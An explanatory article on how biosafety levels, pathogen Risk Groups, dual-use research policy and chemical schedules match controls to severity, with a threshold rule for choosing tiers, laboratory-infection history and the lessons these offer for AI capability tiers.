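# How biosafety levels, dual-use research policy and chemical schedules matched controls to severity, and what carries over to AI models

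## What does it mean to match safety requirements to severity?

Some pathogens, experiments, chemicals and computer systems can do far more harm than others, and the people responsible for them seldom treat them all alike. They commonly sort hazards into tiers, with stricter controls for higher tiers. Nuclear engineers call this a graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) defines it as matching the strictness of control to the risk that comes with losing control. The agency's 2022 glossary, which the Finnish research institute VTT reproduces, adds that the match need hold only "to the extent practicable". That qualification matters because nobody can measure risk exactly and safeguards often can't be adjusted in small steps.

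Biology, chemistry and, more recently, artificial intelligence all have arrangements of this kind.

Biosafety levels classify laboratory work with pathogens. Each level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, is a set of practices, equipment and building features. A separate ranking, the Risk Group, grades the pathogen itself from 1 to 4 by the danger it poses to individuals and the community.

Dual-use research policy classifies experiments. It focuses mainly on dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bars federal funding for one category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous.

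A chemical schedule is a list of chemicals that share a set of legal controls. Both the treaty against chemical weapons and national drug laws use such lists. The treaty also covers unlisted chemicals through its general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose.

AI capability tiers classify models by what they can do. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. If a result is above a set threshold, the model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, a name loosely based on biosafety levels.

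### The parts of a tiered regime

These regimes share the same basic structure. Each one classifies organisms, procedures, substances or software. It assigns them to tiers based on a property or finding, such as whether a disease spreads through the air, whether a chemical's name is on a list, or whether a model passes a test. The tier matters because it determines which safeguards apply, and these range from sealed rooms and expert review to declarations, security and limits on access.

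Someone also has to decide which requirements apply, whether a scientist filling in a form, a committee, a government agency or a conference of treaty members, and it matters who does. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the question of who sets acceptable risk levels for AI a political one, which governments had so far left to the companies.

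The last part is a way to revise the classification, which may be wrong at first or become outdated. For example, a released AI model can move into a higher tier even if its developer changes nothing, because an outsider has found a new way around its refusals or a more skilled group of attackers has appeared. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the classification from before training begins until after release.

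### Hazard and risk

A trigger for safety requirements can track either hazard or risk, and much of the trouble with tiers comes from confusing the two. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, an explainer from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), illustrates the difference. A tiger is a hazard wherever it is, because it can cause serious injuries, but the risk it poses is low behind the bars of a zoo enclosure and high when someone meets it in the wild.

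Hazard is the capacity to cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, as defined in the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020). *Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer from the European Food Safety Authority, defines risk as only the likelihood that a hazard causes harm. That definition is inadequate for sorting hazards into tiers because it leaves out severity, so it would rank a likely rash above an unlikely epidemic.

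The risk of a piece of work depends on the procedure, the setting and the competence of the people doing it, as well as on the pathogen. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. Earlier editions of the manual sorted pathogens into groups and laboratories into levels, and WHO now concedes that this encouraged the misconception that a pathogen's group directly determines the level of laboratory it needs.

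Regulators still rely on hazard because a pathogen's properties are the same in every laboratory, so one committee can assess them once, whereas risk changes from building to building. AI developers have taken a similar shortcut. Caputo and colleagues observe that most AI risk management relies on capability tests, partly because they are relatively simple to run. A capability is a hazard, and how much risk it creates depends on who can access the model, what those people want to do and how capable they are of doing it. AI companies are badly placed to find out about malicious groups, so Caputo and colleagues would leave assessing those groups to governments.

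### Why a few tiers, and who fills them

Judging each case separately would account for the wide variation in risk, but it would take a lot of time and money. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1997) treats the fineness of legal categories as a trade-off. Finer categories produce better behaviour but are harder to write, understand and enforce. For example, a single penalty for all pollutants, set at their average harm, is too weak to deter the worst discharges and too harsh on the mild ones. Separate penalties correct both faults. Fine categories are worth using when harms differ widely and information is easy to obtain, but coarse ones do better when information is hard to obtain.

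Using a few tiers is a compromise between the two. Everything within a tier gets the same minimum safeguards, so some members will get more than they need and others less. Kaplow adds that precision is worth more when a decision governs future conduct, as a licence does, than when a court is only penalising past conduct. Most tier decisions govern future conduct, which is a reason to allow some case-by-case adjustment on top of the tiers.

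Tiers also require people to decide in advance how they will respond to bad news, a benefit that has little to do with the effort of gathering information. A company that waits until launch day to decide what a worrying test result means has a strong incentive to interpret it favorably.

Regulators can decide what belongs in each tier in two ways. A list-based approach applies controls to named agents, substances or experiments, while a risk-based approach sets them by assessing each case against a general definition. Kaplow gives the example of water pollution. A law can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones qualify. With a list, people know in advance what is controlled, but the controls miss any danger that nobody has listed. A general definition covers unlisted dangers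 too, but people have to guess how an assessor will rule.

The difference is one of degree. A general definition becomes more predictable when it comes with published criteria, a partial list, or a government study that everybody expects the court to follow. Individual judgement also does not necessarily draw finer distinctions than rules do. Kaplow points out that people who apply open-ended standards have limited time and money, and that many safety codes draw more distinctions than a jury would. Regulators have nonetheless been moving towards the risk-based approach. WHO adopted it for laboratories in place of a prescriptive one, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the American policy of July 2026 as a switch from a limited list of pathogens to a test of potential consequences.

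### Choosing a tier under uncertainty

Whichever approach regulators use, they can under-classify something, which leaves it with too few controls, or over-classify it, which imposes more controls than its risk warrants. Under-classification is likely to come to light through an accident. Over-classification rarely makes the news, because the harm is mostly work that was never done, or was done slowly and at great expense.

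A simple calculation shows how to trade one against the other. Suppose there are two tiers, and a regulator is unsure which one a thing belongs in. Let p be the probability that it belongs in the stricter tier. Let L be the loss to expect if it does belong there and people handle it too loosely. (L already allows for luck: if loose handling has a one-in-ten chance of causing $5 billion of damage, L is $500 million.) Let e be the share of that loss that the stricter safeguards prevent, and C their extra cost. Assume that a thing which belongs in the looser tier does no damage there. The possible costs are then:

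| | It belongs in the stricter tier (probability p) | It belongs in the looser tier (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator picks the stricter tier | C + (1 − e) × L | C |
| Regulator picks the looser tier | L | 0 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability, the stricter tier costs C + p × (1 − e) × L on average, and the looser tier costs p × L. The stricter tier is the cheaper choice when the first sum is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

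p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives a threshold of C / (e × L), and the regulator should choose the stricter tier whenever p exceeds it.

The American judge Learned Hand used a version of this reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken from its moorings in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of precautions, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the gravity of the injury, L (B < PL). The formula has no term for how well the precautions work, e, but this mattered little in that case because Hand found that a man on board would have called for help and that the nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

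*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. If the patient gives equal weight to the harms of treatment and of disease, that probability is the harm of the treatment (C) divided by the product of its efficacy (e) and the harm of the untreated disease (L). With safeguards as the treatment, this is the same threshold as before, C / (e × L).

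In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory wants to study a newly found virus, and specialists think there is a 2% chance that it belongs in the stricter of two tiers. If it does, loose handling would cost $500 million on average. The stricter safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss and cost an extra $3 million. Then p × e × L is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $8 million. That is more than $3 million, so under the rule the virus goes in the stricter tier, even though it is 98% likely not to belong there.

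With C and e fixed, the threshold depends entirely on L:

| Loss from loose handling (L) | Choose the stricter tier when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 75% |
| $50 million | 7.5% |
| $500 million | 0.75% |
| $5 billion | 0.075% |

A long list of over-classified items does not by itself show that a regime is too cautious, because one would also need to know C and L. For 100 viruses like the one in the example, the strict policy over-classifies about 98. It costs $300 million in safeguards and still leaves $200 million in losses from the other two, for a total of $500 million. The loose policy classifies those 98 correctly but results in $1 billion in losses.

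### What the rule leaves out

The calculation requires a value for p, which is often unknown. A new virus or AI model, for example, has no accident record from which to estimate it. We can still ask whether p is plausibly above 0.75%, which is easier than estimating p itself. But if L is large enough, the threshold falls below any probability that experts can estimate, and whoever supplies L can then use the formula to justify whatever strictness they already had in mind.

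Caputo and colleagues accept that for some AI risks the error bars are too wide for numbers to be useful. They would define tiers for those risks by representative scenarios of harm or, where that fails, by capabilities alone. They also recommend safety buffers to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier, with wider buffers where measurement is poorer or the stakes are higher. Uncertainty alone would not justify a buffer under the rule, since an estimate of p that is as likely to be too high as too low already gives the right answer on average. The better argument for a buffer is that AI tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find how to draw it out, so the results are a lower bound.

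C is also hard to determine. It includes the value of whatever the safeguards slow down or prevent, and people die when a vaccine is delayed, just as they do when a virus escapes. WHO accounts for the expected benefit of the work in its definition of acceptable risk. For AI, Caputo and colleagues think the benefits count in principle but are too diffuse, for now, to weigh against the risks.

The rule also adds up the burdens of a precaution and the harms it prevents as if they all fell on one person. In the medical version they more or less do, because the patient suffers both the disease and the side effects, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much that patient minds one compared with the other. With a laboratory accident, they can fall on different people. Suppose the laboratory in the example pays for the safeguards but would bear only $50 million of the loss, a tenth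 of the total, while its neighbours bear the rest. Its calculation gives 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $0.8 million, which is less than the $3 million the safeguards cost, so it picks the looser tier. An official who would be blamed for an outbreak but pays nothing for the safeguards would lean towards the stricter tier. Both can apply the formula correctly and choose different tiers, so the result depends heavily on who decides. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and its governments should settle how much AI risk is acceptable, because competition pushes companies to cut corners, most of all on their most capable systems.

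## How do biosafety levels match containment to danger?

The four biosafety levels are based partly on records of laboratory infections and partly on judgement about hazards that were hypothetical at the time. Microbiologists have always caught some of the diseases they study, and in the 1940s two of them began to count the cases. The judgement dates from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and worried about dangers that nobody had yet seen.

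### From infection surveys to four levels

In 1949, S. E. Sulkin and R. M. Pike published their first survey, of 222 viral infections caught in laboratories, 21 of them fatal. For their second, in 1951, they sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and gathered 1,342 cases, of which about 3% were fatal and only a third had appeared in the scientific literature. By 1976, Pike's running total had reached 3,921 cases. The first edition (1984) of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), the American guide that defines the biosafety levels, opens with these figures. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) reprints it.

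Sulkin and Pike could seldom tell how people had caught these infections. They traced only 16% of the 1951 cases to a known accident, usually involving a needle or a pipette that someone had sucked on. The share was still below 20% in the 1976 total. In most of the other cases, the only known link was that the person had worked with the microbe. Investigators suspected, but had not confirmed, that people had inhaled aerosols, which are fine droplets that hang in the air.

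Arnold Wedum ran the safety programme at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, from 1944 to 1969. He promoted gas-tight cabinets, protective suits and staff vaccination, as Wilhelmsen and Hawley recount in *Biosafety*, a chapter of a military medical textbook. Many of the safeguards in today's biosafety levels therefore existed before anyone had sorted them into tiers.

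The tiers date from 1969, when a US government booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, divided disease-causing microbes into classes. In the 1974 revision, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) sorted human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they caused. A fifth class held foreign animal diseases that the Department of Agriculture wanted to keep out of the country. This history comes from the introduction to BMBL's fifth edition, which the University of North Carolina reproduces in its *Biological Safety Manual*.

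A laboratory could classify a microbe by danger and still lack a suitable room for it. In 1977, after two employees died of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, CDC appointed a task force to inspect its own laboratories. In CDC's *Report on Biosafety at the Center for Disease Control* (1977), the task force described a virology building with little or no difference between the rooms for Class 2, Class 3 and possibly Class 4 agents. Most of the rooms were fit only for Class 2, and in some, air flowed out into the corridors instead of in from them.

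Infection surveys could not help with the risks of genetic engineering. In 1975 the biochemist Paul Berg organised a conference at Asilomar, in California, on the safety of recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. Participants agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. They also framed biosafety as protecting both laboratory staff and the environment from accidental exposure, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and criteria for assigning experiments to them. With no record of accidents to learn from, NIH had to judge what might go wrong, and it loosened the rules later as experience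 built up. The National Cancer Institute had faced the same difficulty in 1974, when it wrote three levels of containment for animal tumour viruses that might cause cancer in people.

In the first edition of BMBL, CDC and NIH defined four biosafety levels to parallel P1 to P4 and to agree with the criteria for Classes 1 to 4 in the booklet. They also included a summary statement, with a recommended biosafety level, for each of the main pathogens that had infected laboratory workers.

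### How a pathogen gets its Risk Group

The old classes continue as today's Risk Groups. NIH and the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote separate definitions. *Risk Group Classification* (2018), from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), lists them side by side, using the definitions WHO had before its 2020 manual.

| Risk Group | NIH | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No link to disease in healthy adults | Unlikely to cause human or animal disease |
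| 2 | Disease is rarely serious; prevention or treatment often exists | Can cause disease, but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; effective treatment exists and spread is limited |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may exist | Usually causes serious disease, but does not ordinarily spread between individuals; effective treatment exists |
| 4 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment does not usually exist | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily; effective treatment does not usually exist |

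NIH sorts pathogens into risk groups by the severity of the disease and whether medicine can help. WHO also considered how easily the disease spreads, and its criteria can point to different groups for the same disease. Untreated tuberculosis is often fatal and spreads through the air when people cough, which suggests Group 4 under WHO's wording. But drugs can usually cure it, which suggests Group 3 or lower. NIH's list, in the Weizmann Institute's *Appendix B-III. Risk Group 3 (RG3) Agents* (2019), puts it in Group 3.

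Neither organisation gave a formula for combining the criteria, or a death rate that separates one group from the next. Committees have to decide what "usually" and "readily" mean, and they don't always agree. A database kept by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, lists West Nile virus in Group 3 for NIH, Belgium, Canada and Germany, but in Group 2 for the European Community.

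A pathogen's lethality is also a poor guide to its risk group. Wilhelmsen and Hawley give a death rate of 2% or less for untreated brucellosis, yet NIH lists *Brucella* bacteria in Group 3, probably because they infect laboratory staff more often than any other microbe. Wilhelmsen and Hawley say an assessor should consider past laboratory infections, the death rate, the infectious dose, the available vaccines and treatments, and how well the microbe survives outside a host. They also include the worker's exposure, for instance through needles or animal bites, which no ranking of pathogens can include because it depends on the work being done.

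### What each level adds

Each biosafety level includes the safeguards of the level below. The most important equipment is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps aerosols away from the worker and filters its exhaust. The table combines the first edition with the sixth (2020), as described in ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021).

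| Level and typical agents | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BSL-1:** well-understood microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with sharps, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves and coats; work on an open bench | Easy to clean; no separation from the rest of the building |
| **BSL-2:** agents of human disease that pose a moderate risk | Adds limited access and an occupational health programme | Adds a cabinet for procedures that may splash or create aerosols | Ordinary laboratory design is still adequate |
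| **BSL-3:** agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Adds controlled access and double containers for live material leaving the room | Adds a cabinet for all work with live agents, and respirators as needed | Adds two self-closing doors, separation from corridors and inward airflow |
| **BSL-4:** agents of frequently fatal disease that spread by aerosol and have no vaccine or treatment | Adds a change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit and daily checks of critical systems | Adds air-supplied full-body suits or gas-tight cabinets | Adds a sealed shell, airlocks, dedicated ventilation and a steam steriliser that opens on both sides of the wall |

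The steps between biosafety levels are uneven. A lab can move from BSL-1 to BSL-2 mostly by adopting new practices and adding a biosafety cabinet to the same kind of room, but it has to re-engineer the room to reach BSL-3.

BSL-4 also includes some agents that nobody has shown to be that dangerous. The fifth edition's summary table, which North Dakota State University reproduces, assigns close relatives of a BSL-4 agent to BSL-4 until there are data to justify moving them. The threshold rule also supports the stricter tier when the possible loss is this large.

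Biosafety specialists distinguish primary containment, which protects the people in the room, from secondary containment, which protects everyone outside it. Primary containment includes good technique, cabinets, gloves, respirators and suits. Secondary containment includes inward airflow, airlocks, sealed walls and treatment of exhaust air and waste. Nearly everything BSL-2 adds protects the worker. Substantial protection for the community begins at BSL-3, and most of the special features of a BSL-4 building serve that purpose.

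Protecting workers and protecting the public overlap, since an infected worker is one of the most likely ways for a pathogen to leave a laboratory. Most of the outside cases that CDC and NIH could list in 1984 came from infected workers or contaminated belongings. A laboratory worker's wife caught Marburg disease, and six employees of a commercial laundry caught Q fever after handling a laboratory's linens. Two laboratory outbreaks of smallpox in England, in 1973 and 1978, led to three further cases in total. A cabinet that keeps the worker healthy therefore also protects the worker's family, and decontaminating clothes protects people who never enter the building.

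CDC and NIH concluded in 1984 that laboratories had not been shown to threaten the community. Their main evidence was that 109 infections at CDC between 1947 and 1973 had produced no known cases among family or other contacts. But finding no such cases after 109 infections is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3% per infection. Several of the most common laboratory infections, such as brucellosis and tularemia, rarely pass between people, so a record made up largely of such diseases would be weak evidence about one that spreads easily. The case for the most expensive parts of BSL-3 and BSL-4 rested on how bad an escape could be, because too few escapes had occurred to estimate how likely one was.

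### Tuberculosis under the sixth edition

The sixth edition has a six-step risk assessment, in which a laboratory considers both the microbe and the procedure before it picks a level. The summary statements on individual pathogens, in *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements*, are a starting point for that assessment. For tuberculosis, CDC and NIH identify inhaled aerosols as the most important laboratory hazard, because fewer than ten bacteria can cause an infection. Their recommendations then vary with the work:

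| Work | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
| Handling patient specimens without creating aerosols | BSL-2 |
| Growing or handling cultures | BSL-3 |
| Most studies with infected rodents | Animal BSL-2 rooms with animal BSL-3 practices |
| Studies in which rodents are infected through the air | Animal BSL-3 |
| Studies with infected monkeys | Animal BSL-3 practices |
| Handling small amounts of the weakened vaccine strain, BCG | BSL-2, if the laboratory does not grow tuberculosis bacteria and has no BSL-3 rooms |

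A hospital technician and a researcher can therefore work with the same species of pathogen, in the same Risk Group, at different biosafety levels. Infected monkeys have passed tuberculosis to people. Mice and guinea pigs do not cough out infectious droplets, though their soiled bedding can still give off aerosols. A laboratory can also use the practices of one level in the rooms of another, as is usual for work with rodents.

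WHO warns against inferring the biosafety level directly from the Risk Group, and anthrax and West Nile virus support that warning. The level for anthrax can be higher than its Risk Group. Wilhelmsen and Hawley give it as an example of WHO's Group 2, and CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 for the first culture from a patient's specimen but BSL-3 practices for any further culture once the laboratory suspects anthrax. The level for West Nile virus is lower than its Risk Group, since BMBL places it at BSL-2 although NIH ranks it in Group 3.

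The summaries also leave some hard decisions to the laboratory, because they cannot fully account for a sample's concentration or for a strain that has become more virulent or drug-resistant. The tuberculosis statement describes drug-resistant strains as a particular concern but has no separate level for them, even though having a treatment is one of the things that keeps a pathogen out of Group 4. In 1984, CDC and NIH left such adjustments to the laboratory's director, who could choose stricter or looser safeguards than those recommended. The sixth edition involves more people in these decisions, including biosafety officers and the institution's biosafety committee.

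### How much did anyone measure?

Calibrating the levels would require knowing e, the share of the expected loss that a stricter level prevents. Estimating e would require infection rates for similar work at two neighbouring levels. Sulkin and Pike's surveys could not provide these rates because they counted infections but not the people at risk.

The first edition of BMBL included a few infection rates. A Danish survey of clinical chemistry laboratories, published in 1974, found 2.3 cases of hepatitis a year per 1,000 employees. That was seven times the rate in the general population, or about two extra cases a year per 1,000 employees. A 1976 British survey found that medical laboratory workers had five times the usual risk of tuberculosis. Both surveys are good evidence that laboratory work was dangerous, but they could not compare biosafety levels because the levels did not yet exist.

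Recorded laboratory infections fell after 1978, but this does not show that the work became safer. Pike and Sulkin found 4,079 infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, and a worldwide literature search by Harding and Byers found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths over the next 20 years. Harding and Byers thought that better equipment, engineering and training might have contributed to the drop. However, their search would have missed many cases. Two-thirds of the infections in the 1951 survey had never reached the literature, and if the same share went unpublished later, the 1,267 cases would represent about 3,800, or 190 a year, compared with 85 a year in the earlier period. Even reliable counts would not be enough to measure safety, because nobody knows how many people were at risk in either period. The true incidence is very hard to determine, according to the fifth edition's introduction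 in UNC's manual.

Accidents occasionally give a rough idea of the risk of working with too little containment. In one hospital laboratory, a staff member unknowingly grew *Brucella* on an open bench, and eight of the 26 people in the laboratory (31%) caught brucellosis. CDC and NIH now recommend BSL-3 for such cultures. The 31% rate is probably much higher than the average for similar mistakes, since it comes from a single incident that someone wrote up because it went badly.

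Engineers have measured some of the parts precisely. The high-efficiency filters in safety cabinets must stop 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, the size they are worst at catching. Once installed, though, equipment can fall well short of its standard. In 1977 the safety standard for CDC's cabinets was an airflow of 75 feet per minute. When the agency's safety committee tested every cabinet in the virology building, all but two fell below 50, and some had almost no airflow. The building's managers also switched the airflow off between 4:30 and 5:00 p.m. to save energy, and 23% of the staff who used the cabinets had been working at one when this happened.

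Inspections of modern laboratories show better results, though they still measure compliance rather than infections. In *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*, a checklist study of 32 European laboratories in 2016 and 2017, most laboratories scored close to full marks. But BSL-3 laboratories' scores for containment ventilation ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, so two laboratories at the same level may offer quite different protection.

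Experts set everything else by judgement: the number of levels, the boundaries between them and the level for each pathogen. The scientists, clinicians and safety professionals who wrote the summary statements knew the infection reports and had long experience of the work, so they had a reasonable basis for ranking. BSL-3 is very probably safer than BSL-2 for the same task, since it keeps the BSL-2 safeguards and adds more, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much safer it is. Even basic questions about individual safeguards remain open. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project to find the evidence behind biosafety practices, lists how often to recertify cabinets and how to measure a room's airtightness among its research priorities. It attributes some current practice to "folklore" that staff follow out of habit.

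### Which rules are binding?

BMBL is advisory. CDC's catalogue entry for the first edition, *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories* (1984), describes it as a voluntary code of practice and a goal for upgrading laboratories. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* says it is "not intended to be a regulatory document" but acknowledges that some people use it as one. Paul Meechan, one of its editors, told a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* that other countries had based regulations on it.

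The NIH Guidelines have more force because they are a condition of funding. An institution that accepts NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects NIH does not fund, or risk losing that support. They do not bind a company that takes no such support unless a local law or another funder requires it to follow them.

American law directly regulates select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health or agriculture. Anyone who wants to possess, use, store or transfer one must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, and registered laboratories need a written biosafety plan. The list doesn't follow the Risk Groups because it reflects the danger of deliberate misuse as well as accidents. It includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, which is in Risk Group 2, but not the one that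 causes tuberculosis, which is in Risk Group 3.

According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, a European Union directive sets out the levels. Member states have to write directives into national law, so a laboratory in France that grows tuberculosis bacteria without the required containment can be breaking the law, whereas one in Ohio may only be ignoring advice.

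## How often have pathogens been put at the wrong level, and how was that corrected?

Nobody knows how often committees have put pathogens in the wrong tier, because there is no independent answer to check their decisions against. Researchers have looked for mistakes indirectly, by comparing different authorities' decisions about the same pathogen and by studying laboratory accidents. The comparisons show a fair number of likely errors. The accident records are harder to use, because most involve people who did not follow the safeguards they had, and a different tier might not have helped.

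### Where the authorities disagree

Tian and Zheng (2014), in *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, compared the published lists of NIH, the European Union and China pathogen by pathogen, leaving out toxins, fungi and protozoa. For WHO, they could compare only the criteria, because its manual does not assign individual pathogens to groups. China numbers its groups in reverse, with Group 1 the most dangerous, so this selection from their results converts the Chinese numbers to match the other lists.

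| Pathogen | NIH | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The three authorities agreed on most pathogens, but they put eastern equine encephalitis virus in three different groups, and did the same with western equine encephalitis virus. Even finding out what an authority decided can be difficult. Tian and Zheng list West Nile virus in the EU's Group 3, but ABSA International's database lists it in Group 2.

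Some of these differences may not be mistakes. China's top group includes pathogens that nobody has found in China, and a country can reasonably rank a virus higher if it doesn't already circulate there. That doesn't explain why NIH and the EU disagree about Kyasanur Forest disease virus, which is native to India and foreign to both the United States and the EU. NIH and the EU also define Group 4 in much the same way, as severe disease with no usual treatment. If the group numbers mean the same thing in both systems, at least one of them has the virus in the wrong group. On the same assumption, at least two of the three classifications of eastern equine encephalitis virus are wrong.

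The comparison cannot show which ones, because it contains no new information about the viruses. A majority vote would not settle it either, because authorities copy one another, and five countries that agree may all be repeating one committee's opinion. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* (Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) reports that governments without clear rules of their own often turn to American or British ones.

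### The case for moving scrub typhus down a group

Blacksell and colleagues think that nearly everyone has misclassified *Orientia* in the same way. These bacteria cause scrub typhus, a fever that people in Asia and the Pacific catch from the bites of larval mites. The United States, the EU and six other countries treat *Orientia* as Group 3, although the Australian and Singaporean rules do not name it. Regulators there handle it like *Rickettsia*, a related group of bacteria that once included it.

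The argument for Group 2 is that common antibiotics work against the disease and that it poses little risk to the community. A follow-up paper, *Gaps and inconsistencies in the current knowledge and implementation of biosafety* (Blacksell, Le and colleagues, 2024), adds that the disease does not naturally spread from person to person. It cites 25 laboratory infections between 1931 and 2000, with eight deaths, all before antibiotics. The 2019 proposal would still require more than BSL-2 when a laboratory handles large or concentrated amounts or creates aerosols.

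Eight deaths in 25 infections is also a reason for caution. Scrub typhus still fits NIH's definition of Group 3, which can include treatable diseases. The dispute is about whether to judge a disease's severity with or without treatment, which the official definitions don't specify. Nobody has determined how few bacteria can infect a person, and most of the safety evidence comes from experiments on *Rickettsia*. Blacksell and several co-authors work at institutes that study these diseases, so they know the work well and would benefit from lighter rules.

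On balance, they have a good case for routine work, where treatment is available and a cabinet contains the aerosols. Over-classification here does the most harm in countries where the disease is common, since donors often require particular containment before they release money. But argument alone has not persuaded the regulators. Of the eight rulebooks that Blacksell and colleagues compared, six listed the main species, and in 2024 all six still had it in Group 3.

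The classification of a relative, *Rickettsia montanensis*, looks like a clearer error. CDC and NIH say it is not known to cause disease in people and allow work with it at BSL-2. The United Kingdom puts it in Group 3, which by law requires Containment Level 3.

### Wrong tier or failed practice?

If people follow every safeguard that a tier requires and still fall ill, the tier may be too low. An infection after a skipped safeguard is weak evidence about the tier, so accident counts can indicate misclassification only if they separate the two cases.

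Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed recent count, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched journals, databases and online reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal. They attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, including poor technique, inadequate training and misuse of protective equipment. Needlestick injuries accounted for another 7.4% and spills for 7.1%.

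Much of that 69.3% comes from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the infections, 109 of them in a single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. The review attributed 150 of the 154 to procedural error. Among the other 155 infections, the share works out at about 41%. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review covering 2000 to 2024, found 712 infections and concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

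Some infections attributed to procedural error may also have happened because the work was assigned to the wrong tier. Procedural error includes choosing an unsuitable containment device, and a laboratory might choose one because somebody had classified the work too low. The 2023 reviewers recorded each pathogen's Risk Group but not the biosafety level of the room, so their figures cannot show how often this happened. They do show that careless work causes many infections that a higher tier would not obviously prevent.

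Blacksell and colleagues separately counted 16 escapes, which they defined as unintended movements of a pathogen out of its containment. Twelve involved Group 3 pathogens, three Group 2 and one Group 4. They attributed ten to procedural error and one to an engineering failure, and gave no cause for the other five. The engineering failure was a leaking drain that released foot-and-mouth disease virus in England in 2007. In the Group 4 case, old smallpox vials were found in a storeroom at NIH, and nobody was infected. The largest escape by far was at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where using expired disinfectant led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis.

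The split by Risk Group is based on only 16 escapes. Three of them involved anthrax, which NIH and the EU put in different groups, so the choice of list alone can noticeably change the split.

The escapes of the SARS coronavirus in 2003 and 2004 are the clearest examples of failure inside a high tier:

| Place and date | Laboratory | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | BSL-3 | 84 | 1 |
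| Taiwan, December 2003 | BSL-4 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing, April 2004 | BSL-3 | 747 | 11 |

The 2023 review gives the numbers of people, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives the biosafety levels. The Taiwanese laboratory was already at the top level, so no reclassification could have helped. In Singapore, SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. Investigators also reported poor training, poor record-keeping and faulty equipment.

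Contamination like this is a separate problem from choosing the wrong tier for a known pathogen. The people involved are mistaken about what they are handling, so even a perfect list of Risk Groups would not have prevented it. Similar mistakes happened in 2014, when a CDC laboratory sent out a mild bird flu strain without realising that a highly dangerous one had contaminated it, and in 2015, when US military laboratories shipped live anthrax that they had failed to inactivate completely.

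### Why the counts cannot rank the levels

Group 2 pathogens caused 81.2% of the infections in the 2023 review, and Group 4 pathogens caused 1.0%. Far more people handle Group 2 pathogens, so these percentages do not show that BSL-2 laboratories are more dangerous to work in than BSL-4 ones. Like Sulkin and Pike's surveys, the review does not give the number of people at risk.

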